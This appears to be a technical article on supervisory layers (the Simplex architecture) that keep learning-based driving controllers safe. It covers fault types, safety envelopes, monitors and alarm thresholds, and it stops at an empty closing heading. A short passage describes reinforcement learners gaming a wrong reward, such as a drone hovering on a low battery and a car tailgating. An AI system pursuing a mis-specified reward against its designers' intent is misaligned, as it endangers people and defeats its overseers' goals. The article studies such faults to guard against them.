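# Fault-tolerant supervisory layers for learning-based driving controllers

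## What a supervisory layer does and why a learning controller needs one

A supervisory layer, or supervisor, is software that runs beside a car's main driving controller. It checks whether that controller can still keep the car safe, and if the check fails, it gives control of the steering, throttle and brakes to a simpler controller. Engineers have built such layers for factories, aircraft and robots since the 1990s. Cars need them more now that some driving controllers learn from data, especially if they keep learning while the car is on the road.

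### The control loop and the learning controller

A computer drives a car in a loop. Sensors measure the road and the car's own motion, and software uses the measurements to estimate the car's state, which consists of its position in the lane, heading, speed and distance to the vehicle ahead. A controller maps that state to a command. The car moves, its state changes, and the loop repeats. If x is the state and u is the command, the next state is x⁺ = F(x, u), where F represents the physics of the vehicle. If the loop runs twenty times a second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second, roughly motorway speed, covers 1.5 metres between commands.

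A driving controller steers the vehicle and operates the gas and brake. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) treats these as two tasks, steering and gas and brake control, and found that most research projects took on only one of them. A learning controller chooses its commands using a model fitted to data, usually a neural network. One way to fit the model is to train it to imitate a human driver. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN system learned to steer a real vehicle from camera images paired with a human driver's steering. After training on 150 metres of road, it steered on a different road for up to 22 miles without intervention.

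Reinforcement learning does not use human examples. At each step the learner observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number defined by the designer. For example, the designer might give some points for staying near the middle of the lane and a large penalty for a collision. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward over time. The learner improves by trial and error, so it makes mistakes during training. It also needs a great many trials, which is why most of the training usually happens in a simulator.

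A driving controller can stop training before release and keep a fixed policy, or it can continue training on the road, which is called online learning. Online learning is an old idea. Kuutti and colleagues credit Yu, who built on Pomerleau's work, with first suggesting reinforcement learning for steering. Part of the appeal was that the controller could keep improving as it drove. If θ stands for the network's parameters, a fixed controller computes u = π(x; θ₀) for its whole service life. An online learner starts from θ₀ and moves on to θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and each set of parameters gives a slightly different controller.

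### Why testing before release is not enough

Testing a driving controller is hard even when the controller is fixed, because nobody can try it in every situation it may meet. But each test mile is at least evidence about the function that will later drive the customer's car. If the controller learns online, its parameters keep changing after the tests, and the test miles are evidence about the initial parameters, θ₀. At one update per second, 3,600 updates separate the version that passed the tests from the one driving an hour later. Most of those updates may well be harmless, but the test results place no limit on their combined effect.

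The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The agency can assess a learned system before use and assess each new release again. It accepts that nobody can qualify every version of a learning system, so the assurance has to cover the learning itself or happen in operation. It also warns that a learning system may adapt in ways that make it worse, and it treats the whole class as a research topic.

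Road-vehicle regulation faces the same difficulty. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reproduces a session report of GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles. At that session, the carmakers' association OICA backed GRVA's view that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval also needs approval. Taken literally, this would require a new approval after every relevant update, and no authority could grant approvals as fast as a control loop runs.

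A learning controller can be improved by recording data on the road, retraining at the factory and releasing a tested update. The FAA describes this route for learned systems, and it is probably the better one for many purposes. Cao, Mao and colleagues, who build systems that learn online, argue in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) that the controller should learn on the real machine, from its live data, because a simulator never quite matches that machine and because the real world produces events that no designer listed in advance and for which almost no past data exist. Factory retraining on recorded data would also address some of this, but more slowly. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify a policy that is still changing, and they argue that it should therefore run on a fault-tolerant architecture. Their experiments with a controller that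 was still learning used a cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart) and a real four-legged robot, not a car.

### Fault, error, failure

The term "fault-tolerant" here relies on a distinction between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech blurs. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it is dormant until it produces one.

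A steering network that learns online through a dry month can end up with parameters that suit only dry asphalt. Those parameters are a fault, which stays dormant on dry roads. In the first wet bend, the network computes too sharp a steering command, which is an error. If the command reaches the wheels and the car slides out of its lane, the car has failed. A supervisor works in the short time between the wrong command and the slide.

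Avižienis and colleagues list four ways to make a system dependable. Fault prevention keeps faults from arising, which for a learning controller would mean cleaner data, better rewards or more cautious updates. Fault removal finds and eliminates them. Fault forecasting estimates how many remain and what they might do. Fault tolerance assumes that some faults are present and aims to avoid failure anyway. Online learning especially weakens the first two, because a new fault can enter after the last test. They divide a system's life into development and use, with acceptance tests in between, and count any modification during use as maintenance by an outside agent, such as a repairman. A controller that learns while driving continues its own development during use, without an outside agent to check the result.

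The traditional way to tolerate faults is to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority. This works when a chip fails, but not when the program contains a mistake, since every copy contains the same one. In its review of earlier work, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends this objection to learned components, whose design faults tend to show up in all the copies at once. For example, three copies of the dry-road network would produce the same wrong steering angle. *Synergistic Simplex* recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensors instead.

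### The Simplex architecture

The best-known answer came from research on software updates, not learning. In the early 1990s, Lui Sha and other researchers were working on the problem that factories and armed forces were afraid to update their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a better process and proved it on a pilot line. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production. Majority voting made updates even harder, a problem the paper calls the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes the upgraded ones, but if they upgrade the majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails.

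Sha and colleagues' solution was analytic redundancy, in which two controllers may give different outputs as long as both meet the stated requirements. Oxygen masks back up an airliner's pressurised cabin in this way, since they are far less pleasant but keep the passengers alive. In their Simplex architecture, new application software runs beside a trusted "safety unit" and communicates with the outside only through that unit. For a demonstration, they had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, adding whatever bugs they liked. They report that the changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. They give no count of attempts, and people wrote the changes, so the demonstration involved no learning. Three years later, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control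 system upgrades*, applied the design to a vapour-deposition process used in making semiconductors.

Online learning is similar, because each parameter update is a small software upgrade on a running machine. In the 1995 design, a new unit first ran on live inputs without controlling the machine, and it took control only after its outputs had settled. Basic online learning has no such trial period, so the controller drives the car with the new parameters at the next cycle.

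A Simplex design has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, which in this setting is the learning controller;
- a backup controller, simpler and usually built on a physical model of the vehicle;
- a monitor, with a rule that switches between the two controllers.

Here, the supervisor is everything except the learning controller. In each cycle, the learning controller proposes a command. If the command passes the monitor's check, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup's command replaces it.

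*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle of "using simplicity to control complexity" with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have a slow sorting routine that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot prove correct. They allow the fast routine to rearrange the list but not to add, alter or delete items, then check in one pass whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast routine overruns its time limit, the slow routine does the sorting, so the output is always correct even if the fast routine is faulty.

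It is easy to check that a list is sorted, but often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's monitor therefore checks where a command might lead. It rejects any command that might carry the system to a state where stability is in doubt, and allows the rest. The monitor must also intervene while a backup controller can still recover the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has hit nothing yet but which no backup controller can stop in time.

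Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which carries two controllers that don't learn, a sophisticated one written for that aircraft and a second one derived from the control laws of the older 747. While the sophisticated controller is in control, the aircraft should stay within the region where the second could keep it stable.

The scheme reduces what engineers have to verify. Sha names three properties: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault on a stated list. Engineers can verify all three without analysing the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out the most important consequence for online learning, which is that engineers need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes, because the guarantee holds for any command it might send. If the original proof was sound,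 it remains valid as the controller goes from θ₀ to θ₃₆₀₀.

Hobbs and colleagues use the broader term runtime assurance for this approach, which keeps a system safe through checks during operation without requiring every component to be proven beforehand. Simplex is one example. Another is the safety filter, which changes a proposed command only as much as safety requires instead of replacing it outright.

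### A supervisor is not a safety driver

Companies that test automated cars often put a person behind the wheel to take over when something goes wrong. Sha, however, treats people as components that need supervision. In one of his examples, a hospital patient controls a pump of potentially lethal painkiller, and the pump has to be safe even though nobody can verify the patient. A safety driver likewise has no specification, and their reactions vary with attention and fatigue. Engineers write a software supervisor's intervention rule in advance, so they can work out which states trigger it and how long the switch takes. But they lose a person's ability to notice a hazard that nobody thought to put in the rule.

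A near-accident in May 2016 shows the difference in speed between human and automatic intervention. As Hobbs and colleagues recount it, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered a recovery by radio at about 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the time of the third call, an automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The comparison is a little unfair because the instructor had only a radio, whereas a safety driver has hands near the wheel, but the automatic system did not need anyone to be conscious.

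A test car may well carry both, and then nobody can tell from a clean record alone whether the software or the person kept it clean.

### What stays unverified

Several papers qualify the claim that only the simple part needs verification. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) relax it by showing that run-time checks can replace advance proof even for the backup controller, which lets designers use backups that work well in practice but are hard to verify. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, tightens it. The original design handles software faults, but a physical failure can change how the machine moves, and the backup may no longer suit it. A burst tyre could have this effect on a car. Hobbs and colleagues make the more general point that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real vehicle departs far enough from that model.

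A supervisory layer can also limit performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, used a Simplex design on a path-tracking task for mobile robots, with a main controller trained by imitation. The system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. But the main controller may operate only where engineers have certified that the backup can recover, so a cautious certificate restricts even an excellent controller. A bad learning controller would leave the car on its backup much of the time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore warn against treating runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

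Researchers now describe the supervisor's role in fairly modest terms. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) use the runtime layer to "constrain" the learning controller's "operational authority", so that it may act only while the conditions that justify relying on it hold. The backup controller need not drive as well as the learning controller, or even do the same job. It might only brake, or hold the car to a low speed, provided engineers can establish that it does so safely within a defined range of conditions. Zheng and colleagues do not expect this to make the learning controller itself verifiable.

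## Specifying the faults to tolerate and the limits to hold

A supervisor can be expected to handle only the faults its designers planned for, so they start by listing those faults. For example, nobody can judge a backup controller until the designers have specified whether it must handle a burst tyre as well as a bad steering command. The designers must also state the limits the car has to stay within, in a form that a computer can check many times a second.

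*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sorts the causes of hazardous events into four groups: random hardware faults, systematic faults (mistakes in the design or the code), performance limitations such as a sensor that misses an object, and outside situations such as a careless driver in another car. Online learning is hard to place in this scheme because a new systematic fault can appear in the middle of a journey. The table below sorts faults by where they arise and gives learning its own rows. The last column assumes a simple supervisor that receives the car's position, heading and speed but has no access to the controller's internals.

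| Origin | Fault | What the car does | Noticeable from the state alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Divergence: internal estimates grow without limit | Often nothing odd at first, then erratic or extreme manoeuvres | Late |
| Learning | Unsafe exploration: the learner tries a dangerous action | Swerves or accelerates suddenly | Yes, with little time to react |
| Learning | Forgetting: an old skill disappears | Drives well until the old situation returns | Only when it returns |
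| Learning | Wrong reward | Drives smoothly towards the wrong goal | Only if it breaks a stated limit |
| Learning | Corrupted stored experience | Anything from no change to slow worsening | Only the effects |
| Software and timing | Late or missing commands | Weaves, turns late, brakes late | Yes, but not the cause |
| Actuators and tyres | Weak steering, burst tyre | Responds too little, or pulls to one side | Yes, but not the cause |
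| Perception | Missed object, misplaced lane line | Drives smoothly in the wrong place | No, if the supervisor uses the same faulty estimate |
| Environment | Conditions outside the training data | Slides or overshoots | Usually, once the car strays |

### Faults in learning

Many reinforcement learners train both a policy network and a critic network that estimates how much reward will follow from each action. The critic learns partly from its own earlier estimates, so an overestimate can compound without limit. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained simulated robots with settings that make this divergence common. On a two-legged walker, 31 of 64 runs diverged within 80,000 steps, although the runs differed only in random seed. At step 15,000, the estimates in the runs that later failed were typically still more than a hundred times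 smaller than at the point of failure.

We can infer little about a production car from those failure rates, because Bu and colleagues chose very large critics without the usual stabilising layers, and smaller standard networks stayed bounded in a shorter test. The timing of the fault is more relevant, because it builds up inside the critic, and a supervisor that monitors only the car's motion can't detect it until the policy begins to act on the bad estimates.

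Exploration is a normal part of reinforcement learning, since the learner has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. On a road, that could mean a twitch of the steering beside a lorry. Exploration can also be programmed incorrectly. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, a 2021 taxonomy, listed eleven kinds of mistake specific to such programs. *muPRL* (2024) compared that list with problems that developers had posted online and kept six of the eleven, including exploration that fades too quickly or too slowly. If it fades too slowly, the car keeps experimenting for longer than it should.

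Forgetting is easier to measure. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated car to park in spaces at four different angles, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. Two of the three learning methods lost perpendicular parking soon after the angle changed. The third kept the skill until about step 1.25 million. It learned from a replay buffer, which stored the latest million steps of experience, and the skill faded as the old data dropped out. At twenty steps a second, a million steps is just under 14 hours of driving, so a buffer of that size would lose its data on icy roads from one winter long before the next.

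An update can also do harm without any forgetting. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two trained driving planners, which choose a car's path, offline on recorded real-world driving. They then tested the planners in simulation, where each decision affects what happens next. In 24 runs, no method of updating measurably improved on the original planner. For one planner, six of the twelve runs brought its paths closer to the recorded human ones, but after all twelve it drove worse in the simulator. On average, the loss was already present right after the planner learned each group of scenarios, so a test that looks only for lost skills would have missed it. Nobody updated these planners on a moving vehicle, but the result suggests that the fault list should define this fault as the controller becoming worse, for whatever reason, than the version that passed the tests.

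A wrong reward is harder to catch because the learner may be working perfectly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that is rewarded for covering users and hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that even carefully chosen rewards often produce behaviour the designer did not want. A car rewarded for progress might learn to follow too closely while still keeping an excellent lane position.

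Faulty records can mislead a learner even when the reward function is correct. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) altered the observations, actions and rewards sent to controllers learning four simulated tasks. When up to a tenth of the values were wrong, checking whether rewards had risen as expected caught at most one run in ten. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both of the study's checks on the learning curve, 723 ended with policies close to those trained on clean data. But when every reward read zero, the log for a pendulum task showed the best possible score, while the true scores lay between −1,196 and −1,639. Gou and Lu did not test replay buffers, which could feed the same bad record into many updates. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) adds that a corrupted reward can mislead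 a learner even when the recorded behaviour is unremarkable, so watching the car drive would not reveal the fault.

### How a learner changes its own data

A controller that learns while driving affects its own training data, because each update changes the policy and therefore the states the car passes through. For example, a lane-keeping controller that becomes very good at holding the centre records almost no data near the lane edges. Later updates may then worsen its behaviour there without any sign in the recent data, and the fault appears when a gust of wind pushes the car sideways.

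Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, analysed this effect for networks trained on examples. Lippi separates three errors:

- Identification error arises while engineers collect the training data. A basic controller has to keep the machine stable, its commands react to random disturbances, and the network learns some of that noise as if it were physics.
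- Action error arises when the trained network starts to act and takes the machine into states that differ from its training data.
- Tracking error arises when the network learns online. The best parameters shift as the states shift, and the network lags behind them.

For small errors, Lippi derives the change in the state as Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹Λθ̃, where θ̃ is the error in the parameters, Λ converts it into a push on the state at each step, and Φ describes how much of a deviation remains at the next step. If 90% remains, the factor (I − Φ)⁻¹ is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a steady push of 1 centimetre per step eventually produces a 10-centimetre offset. In a strongly nonlinear system, such an offset can move the machine into a region where the formula no longer holds.

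Lippi tested the idea on a simulated Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system representing one joint of a wearable robot. Its state follows x⁺ = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + u + w, where u is the command and w is random noise. The cubic term adds 0.004 at x = 0.3 but 0.15 at x = 1. A conventional controller first followed a wave of amplitude 0.3 for 150 samples, and a network with eight neurons learned from what the controller had failed to correct. Lippi then froze the network, added its corrections to the controller's commands, and set a much larger wave as the target.

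The system with the frozen network diverged in 64 of 100 trials. In the other 36, its mean squared tracking error was 0.122, compared with 0.204 for the conventional controller alone and 0.004 for a network that kept learning. A network that learned too slowly had an error of 0.71, and one that learned fast with no cap on the size of its updates had an error of 19.3. Lippi's theory requires the learning rate to stay below 2/L, where L bounds how sharply the learner's loss function curves. L is impractical to calculate on a running machine, so the successful version capped the size of each update instead.

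The frozen network's average looks better than it should because it leaves out the 64 failures. The network also began to act at the same time as the wave grew, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the drift the network caused by itself. Still, on this one simulated joint, freezing the network did not make it safe, and learning at the wrong speed was worse than using no network. A fault list for an online learner should probably include updates that are too slow as well as too fast.

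### Faults outside the learner

Timing faults are the easiest to quantify. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes simulation tests that added delay to trained driving networks. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the networks completed at least 91% of their routes. With 200 milliseconds, they completed fewer than 9% and collided on at least 83%. Performance dropped suddenly at around 150 milliseconds, during which a car at motorway speed travels 4.5 metres. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) points out that the total delay from sensor to actuator needs a bound even if every program in between meets its own deadline. A supervisor that uses a clock to check the age of each command would catch a timing fault sooner than one that waits for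 the car to weave.

Mechanical faults include tyre blowouts, failed power steering and actuators that deliver only part of the commanded output, all of which appear in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of planning for emergencies. The supervisor has to compare the steering command with the vehicle's response to distinguish weak steering from a weak command, because the two look much alike from the vehicle's state alone. The distinction matters because replacing the learning controller does not repair the steering. Törngren and colleagues assume that the vehicle can compensate for many of its own faults, but they make an exception for a flat tyre.

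A perception fault makes the estimated state wrong. If a camera mistakes an old road marking for the lane edge, the car can drive half out of its lane while its computed lateral error is zero, and a supervisor that relies on the same camera will not detect the fault.

The last category is conditions that no designer anticipated. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) gives freezing rain as an example of these "unknown unknowns". Cao and colleagues tested a mild version on their simulated cart-pole by setting the friction outside the range used in training. The fixed controller and one that kept learning without a supervisor both left the permitted region, while a learning controller with a supervisor stayed inside it in the plotted trials. The supervisor's trigger checked only how close the pole and cart were to the boundary, so it did not have to identify the friction. The main advantage of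 limits on the state is that a single check can catch several faults that have the same effect on the car. The supervisor still needs a backup controller that works under the changed friction.

### From limits to an ellipsoid

To write such limits, designers usually measure the state as a deviation from where the car should be. For lane keeping, let e be the distance from the lane centre in metres, ψ the heading error in radians, and s = (e, ψ) the state. A car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 1 metre to spare on each side, so a natural starting point is |e| < 1. Suppose the designer also requires |ψ| < 0.2, about 11 degrees.

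Mao and colleagues write these limits as −c < Cs < c, where each row of the matrix C defines a quantity and the matching entry of c is its limit. The states that satisfy every inequality form the safe set. Here C is the identity matrix, c is (1, 0.2), and the safe set is a rectangle. A row can also combine state variables. For example, e + 2ψ is roughly the lateral position of a point two metres ahead of the car's centre. For a real four-legged robot that was still learning, Cao and colleagues limited heading error to 0.2 radians, turning rate to 0.3 radians per second and body height to within 0.12 metres of the commanded height. They also limited the error in forward speed to the size of the commanded speed.

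A state can satisfy every limit and still make a violation unavoidable, as in Hobbs and colleagues' example of a car two feet from a wall. At 30 metres per second, a car with e = 0.99 and ψ = 0.19, pointing outwards, is moving sideways at 5.7 metres per second and will cross the limit in less than two thousandths of a second. The recoverable set excludes such states because it contains only those from which the backup controller can keep the car inside the safe set from then on. It therefore depends on the backup controller, the speed and the road surface, and rarely has a simple formula.

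Designers therefore often use a simpler region, the safety envelope. A common choice is an ellipsoid, the set of states where V(s) = sᵀPs is at most 1 for some positive definite matrix P. V(s) combines all the limits into one number, which is convenient because a learner's reward is also one number. Cao and colleagues build part of their reward from the same P. Mao and colleagues use optimisation to find P from C and c, and they prove that the resulting ellipsoid is the largest that fits inside the safe set.

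For lane keeping, P can be worked out by hand. The ellipse should touch the rectangle at e = 1 when ψ = 0, and at ψ = 0.2 when e = 0, so the diagonal entries of P are 1/1² = 1 and 1/0.2² = 25. This gives P = diag(1, 25) and V = e² + 25ψ². The ellipse covers 79% of the rectangle and leaves out the corners, where both errors are large. With separate limits on more quantities, the largest ellipsoid fills less of the safe set, 52% for three quantities and 31% for four.

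A supervisor that waits until V = 1 leaves itself no room, so Cao and colleagues set the trigger on their four-legged robot at 0.65. Applied to the lane-keeping example, it gives:

- V(0.6, 0.1) = 0.36 + 25 × 0.01 = 0.61, so the learning controller keeps control;
- V(0.7, 0.1) = 0.49 + 25 × 0.01 = 0.74, so the supervisor intervenes.

Neither state is close to breaking a limit by itself, but the trigger responds to the combination. Mao and colleagues instead shrink every limit by the same factor, to leave time for computation, communication and the actuators' response. With a factor of 0.8, the limits become 0.8 metres and 0.16 radians, and the state (0.7, 0.1) passes.

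The proof about the largest ellipsoid concerns only geometry, so it does not show that the trigger fires early enough for the car to recover. For example, the state (0.6, 0.1) does not fire the trigger. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, a car in this state is drifting outwards at about 3 metres per second with 0.4 metres left. Stopping the drift in that distance takes a sideways acceleration of 3²/(2 × 0.4), or about 11 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide even on dry asphalt, so the trigger would fire too late. At a town speed of 10 metres per second, the same state needs only about 1.25 metres per second squared, which is easy on a dry road but may be too much on ice.

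The ellipse can also be too strict. The state (0.7, −0.1), in which the car points back towards the lane centre, also gives 0.74 and fires the trigger. A matrix P with nonzero off-diagonal entries can tilt the ellipse to treat the two headings differently. In either case, engineers must check the envelope against the backup controller and the vehicle's physics before calling it recoverable.

### Hazards that the limits leave out

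A car with V = 0 is perfectly positioned in its lane but may still be about to hit a stopped lorry, so the designer can add a limit on the gap ahead. A two-second gap, for example, gives the linear limit d − 2v ≥ 0, where d is the gap and v is the car's speed. Recoverability then depends on what the vehicle ahead does. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the car behind takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 90 metres to stop. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it travels 56 metres, and a gap of 34 metres is enough. If it hits a fallen load and stops dead, the gap has to be 90 metres. A two-second gap is 60 metres at this speed, which is enough if the vehicle ahead brakes hard but not if it stops dead.

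Because designers cannot list every dangerous situation in advance, Törngren and colleagues estimate the risk over the next few seconds and require it to stay below a threshold. In their design, the main driving system is responsible for handling the mistakes of other road users, and the supervisor takes over if the main system fails to carry out its own safety manoeuvre. They leave open how far a supervisor can make up for weak perception, and they found it difficult to derive limits that cover all relevant hazards.

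Limits on motion also don't cover where the car is going. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands that skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up the trip's budget. The planner followed fixed rules, but a learned planner with a wrong reward could make similar choices. A Simplex supervisor that monitored only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car entered a restricted area in 31% of those runs. Tsai and Hariri then added checkpoints, restricted areas and the remaining budget to the limits, and had the monitor predict whether each command would break them. The share of successful trips rose from 44% to 73%, although the monitor detected only 59% of the faults.

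## Detecting that the learning controller is failing

A monitor has to check many times a second whether the learning controller can still keep the car within its limits. It can measure how close the car is to the edge of the safety envelope, compare the car's motion with a model's prediction, predict where the proposed command would lead, or examine the learner's internal state.

| Monitor | What it measures | How early it warns | What it misses |
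|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope distance | The car's present state | Late, once the car has strayed | Hazards outside the stated limits; errors in the estimated state |
| Residual | Predicted motion against measured motion | Soon after the car or the road changes | Bad commands that the car carries out correctly |
| Forward prediction | States that the proposed command could lead to | Up to the length of the prediction | Errors in the model; surprises from other road users |
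| Learner's internals | Uncertainty, unfamiliar inputs, parameter updates | Possibly before the car moves wrongly | Confident mistakes; slow drift |

### Distance from the safety envelope

The simplest monitor estimates the state s, computes V(s) = sᵀPs, and raises an alarm if V exceeds a trigger such as 0.65. This takes a few multiplications. The monitor uses nothing from the learning controller, so updates to the controller's parameters cannot make it out of date.

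Its weakness is that it gives little warning. For example, suppose the lane-keeping envelope is V = e² + 25ψ², and a car is travelling at 30 metres per second in the middle of its lane when a bad command turns it 0.1 radians outwards. V is then 0.25, and the car drifts sideways at 3 metres per second. If the heading stays the same, V passes the alarm threshold of 0.65 after 0.21 seconds and reaches 1, the edge of the envelope, after 0.29 seconds. The alarm comes 0.08 seconds before the car leaves the envelope, less than two cycles of a controller that runs twenty times a second.

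Simple distance limits can also make poor alarms. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested a two-second gap rule on 100 trajectories planned by a driving model. The rule flagged four of the nine unsafe trajectories and 33 of the 91 safe ones.

### Predicted motion against measured motion

A residual is the difference between a model's prediction and the measurement that follows. In each cycle, the monitor predicts the next state from the current state and command. One cycle later, it subtracts the prediction from the measured state and divides by σ, the typical prediction error in normal driving. Suppose the model predicts that the car will turn at 0.10 radians per second, and the gyroscope measures 0.04. If σ is 0.01, the scaled residual is −6, which is far outside normal variation. Ice, weak steering or a damaged tyre could explain it, and the monitor may raise an alarm while the car is still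 near the middle of its lane.

But this monitor misses most bad decisions, because it checks the car and the road more than the controller. If a learner with a wrong reward steers smoothly towards the kerb, the car turns just as the model predicts, and the residual stays near zero until the impact.

*Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the residual for learning as well. Its networks predict sensor measurements and keep adjusting their parameters to reduce the squared error. The design makes each network reconstruct signals across space or predict them over time, because a network could otherwise reduce the error to zero by copying its input and learn nothing. Shen and colleagues add that a large residual can indicate conditions outside the training data.

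Using the network's residual to detect faults may conflict with letting the network keep learning. If a steering motor weakens slowly, the network learns to predict the weak response, the residual shrinks, and the alarm stops even though the steering has not improved. A second predictor with fixed parameters would avoid this. Shen and colleagues describe only the architecture and leave the full stability proof and tests on specific tasks to other papers.

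### Setting the alarm threshold

A lower alarm threshold catches more failures, and catches them sooner, but it also causes more false alarms. If the residual in normal driving is independent Gaussian noise and the alarm fires at four standard deviations in either direction, each check has about a 1 in 15,800 chance of a false alarm. At 100 checks a second, that is a false alarm about every 160 seconds.

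If the monitor waits for three alarms in a row, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.0000633³, and the average time between false alarms rises to about 1,250 years. The two extra checks take 20 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 0.6 metres.

Real errors are correlated, which can remove this apparent benefit. A crosswind or a banked bend pushes the residual the same way for many checks in a row. Suppose the error keeps one value for half a second, or 50 checks, and then changes to another. There are then only two independent values a second, and an alarm on a single check fires about every 2.2 hours. An alarm that needs three checks in a row fires just as often, because any error that passes the threshold stays beyond it for all 50 checks.

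The 20-millisecond delay also depends on the fault being large. If a fault shifts the residual by exactly four standard deviations, noise leaves the residual above the threshold on only half of the checks. Getting three such checks in a row then takes 14 checks on average, or 140 milliseconds. For a shift of three standard deviations, the average wait is about three seconds, during which the car travels 90 metres.

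*LSRE* (2025) tested its classifier for risky situations on 30 minutes of normal driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. The classifier wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames. A hysteresis filter, which stops the alarm from switching on and off with every small change in the score, reduced this to 0.98%. If the errors had been independent, requiring three flagged frames in a row would have reduced it to about 0.06%. The comparison is rough because the two rules differ, but it suggests how much assuming independence can underestimate false alarms.

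### Predicting where a command leads

In the lane-keeping example, the car's heading and speed showed at once that it would leave its lane. Forward prediction uses this information. The simplest version is time to collision, which is the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. A simulated rollout uses a model of the car to predict its path from the current state and checks whether that path breaks a limit.

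A rollout follows one path, or a few. Reachability analysis covers every path that the uncertainty allows:

1. Start with all the states that fit the sensor readings.
2. Apply the proposed command, and calculate every state the car could be in one step later, allowing for any disturbance within a stated range.
3. Repeat this up to the end of the prediction, using the backup controller's commands after the first step.
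4. Raise an alarm if any of these states breaks a limit, or if the last set extends outside the recoverable set.

For example, suppose a car at 30 metres per second is 0.5 metres from the lane centre, give or take 0.1, and points outwards by 0.02 radians, give or take 0.01. Assume for simplicity that its heading doesn't change, so it drifts outwards at between 0.3 and 0.9 metres per second. After half a second, a rollout from the best estimate puts it at 0.8 metres, inside the 1-metre limit. The reachable set runs from 0.55 to 1.05 metres, so reachability analysis raises an alarm. If the prediction covered only 0.2 seconds, the set would end at 0.78 metres and there would be no alarm.

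If the model and the disturbance range are right and the monitor raises no alarm, the car is guaranteed to stay within its limits for the length of the prediction. A model of a dry road will give the wrong set of states the car could reach on ice. The prediction also depends on assumptions about other road users. If these cover everything other road users could do, the monitor will reject many harmless commands.

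Tsai and Hariri varied how many steps ahead the monitor in their simulated car predicts. The monitor rejects commands that would make the trip impossible to complete. It reacted too late when it predicted only one or two steps ahead, and they judged four steps the best compromise. On trips without faults, the rate of false rejections was 1% with one step, 8% with four and 11% with six, but only 2% with eight. The odd drop at eight steps could be chance. The success rates for these trips are all multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only about six trips per setting.

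Such forecasts are also useful before release. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used them to find near misses in simulation and then searched nearby situations for crashes. Their method exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor.

### Signs inside the learner

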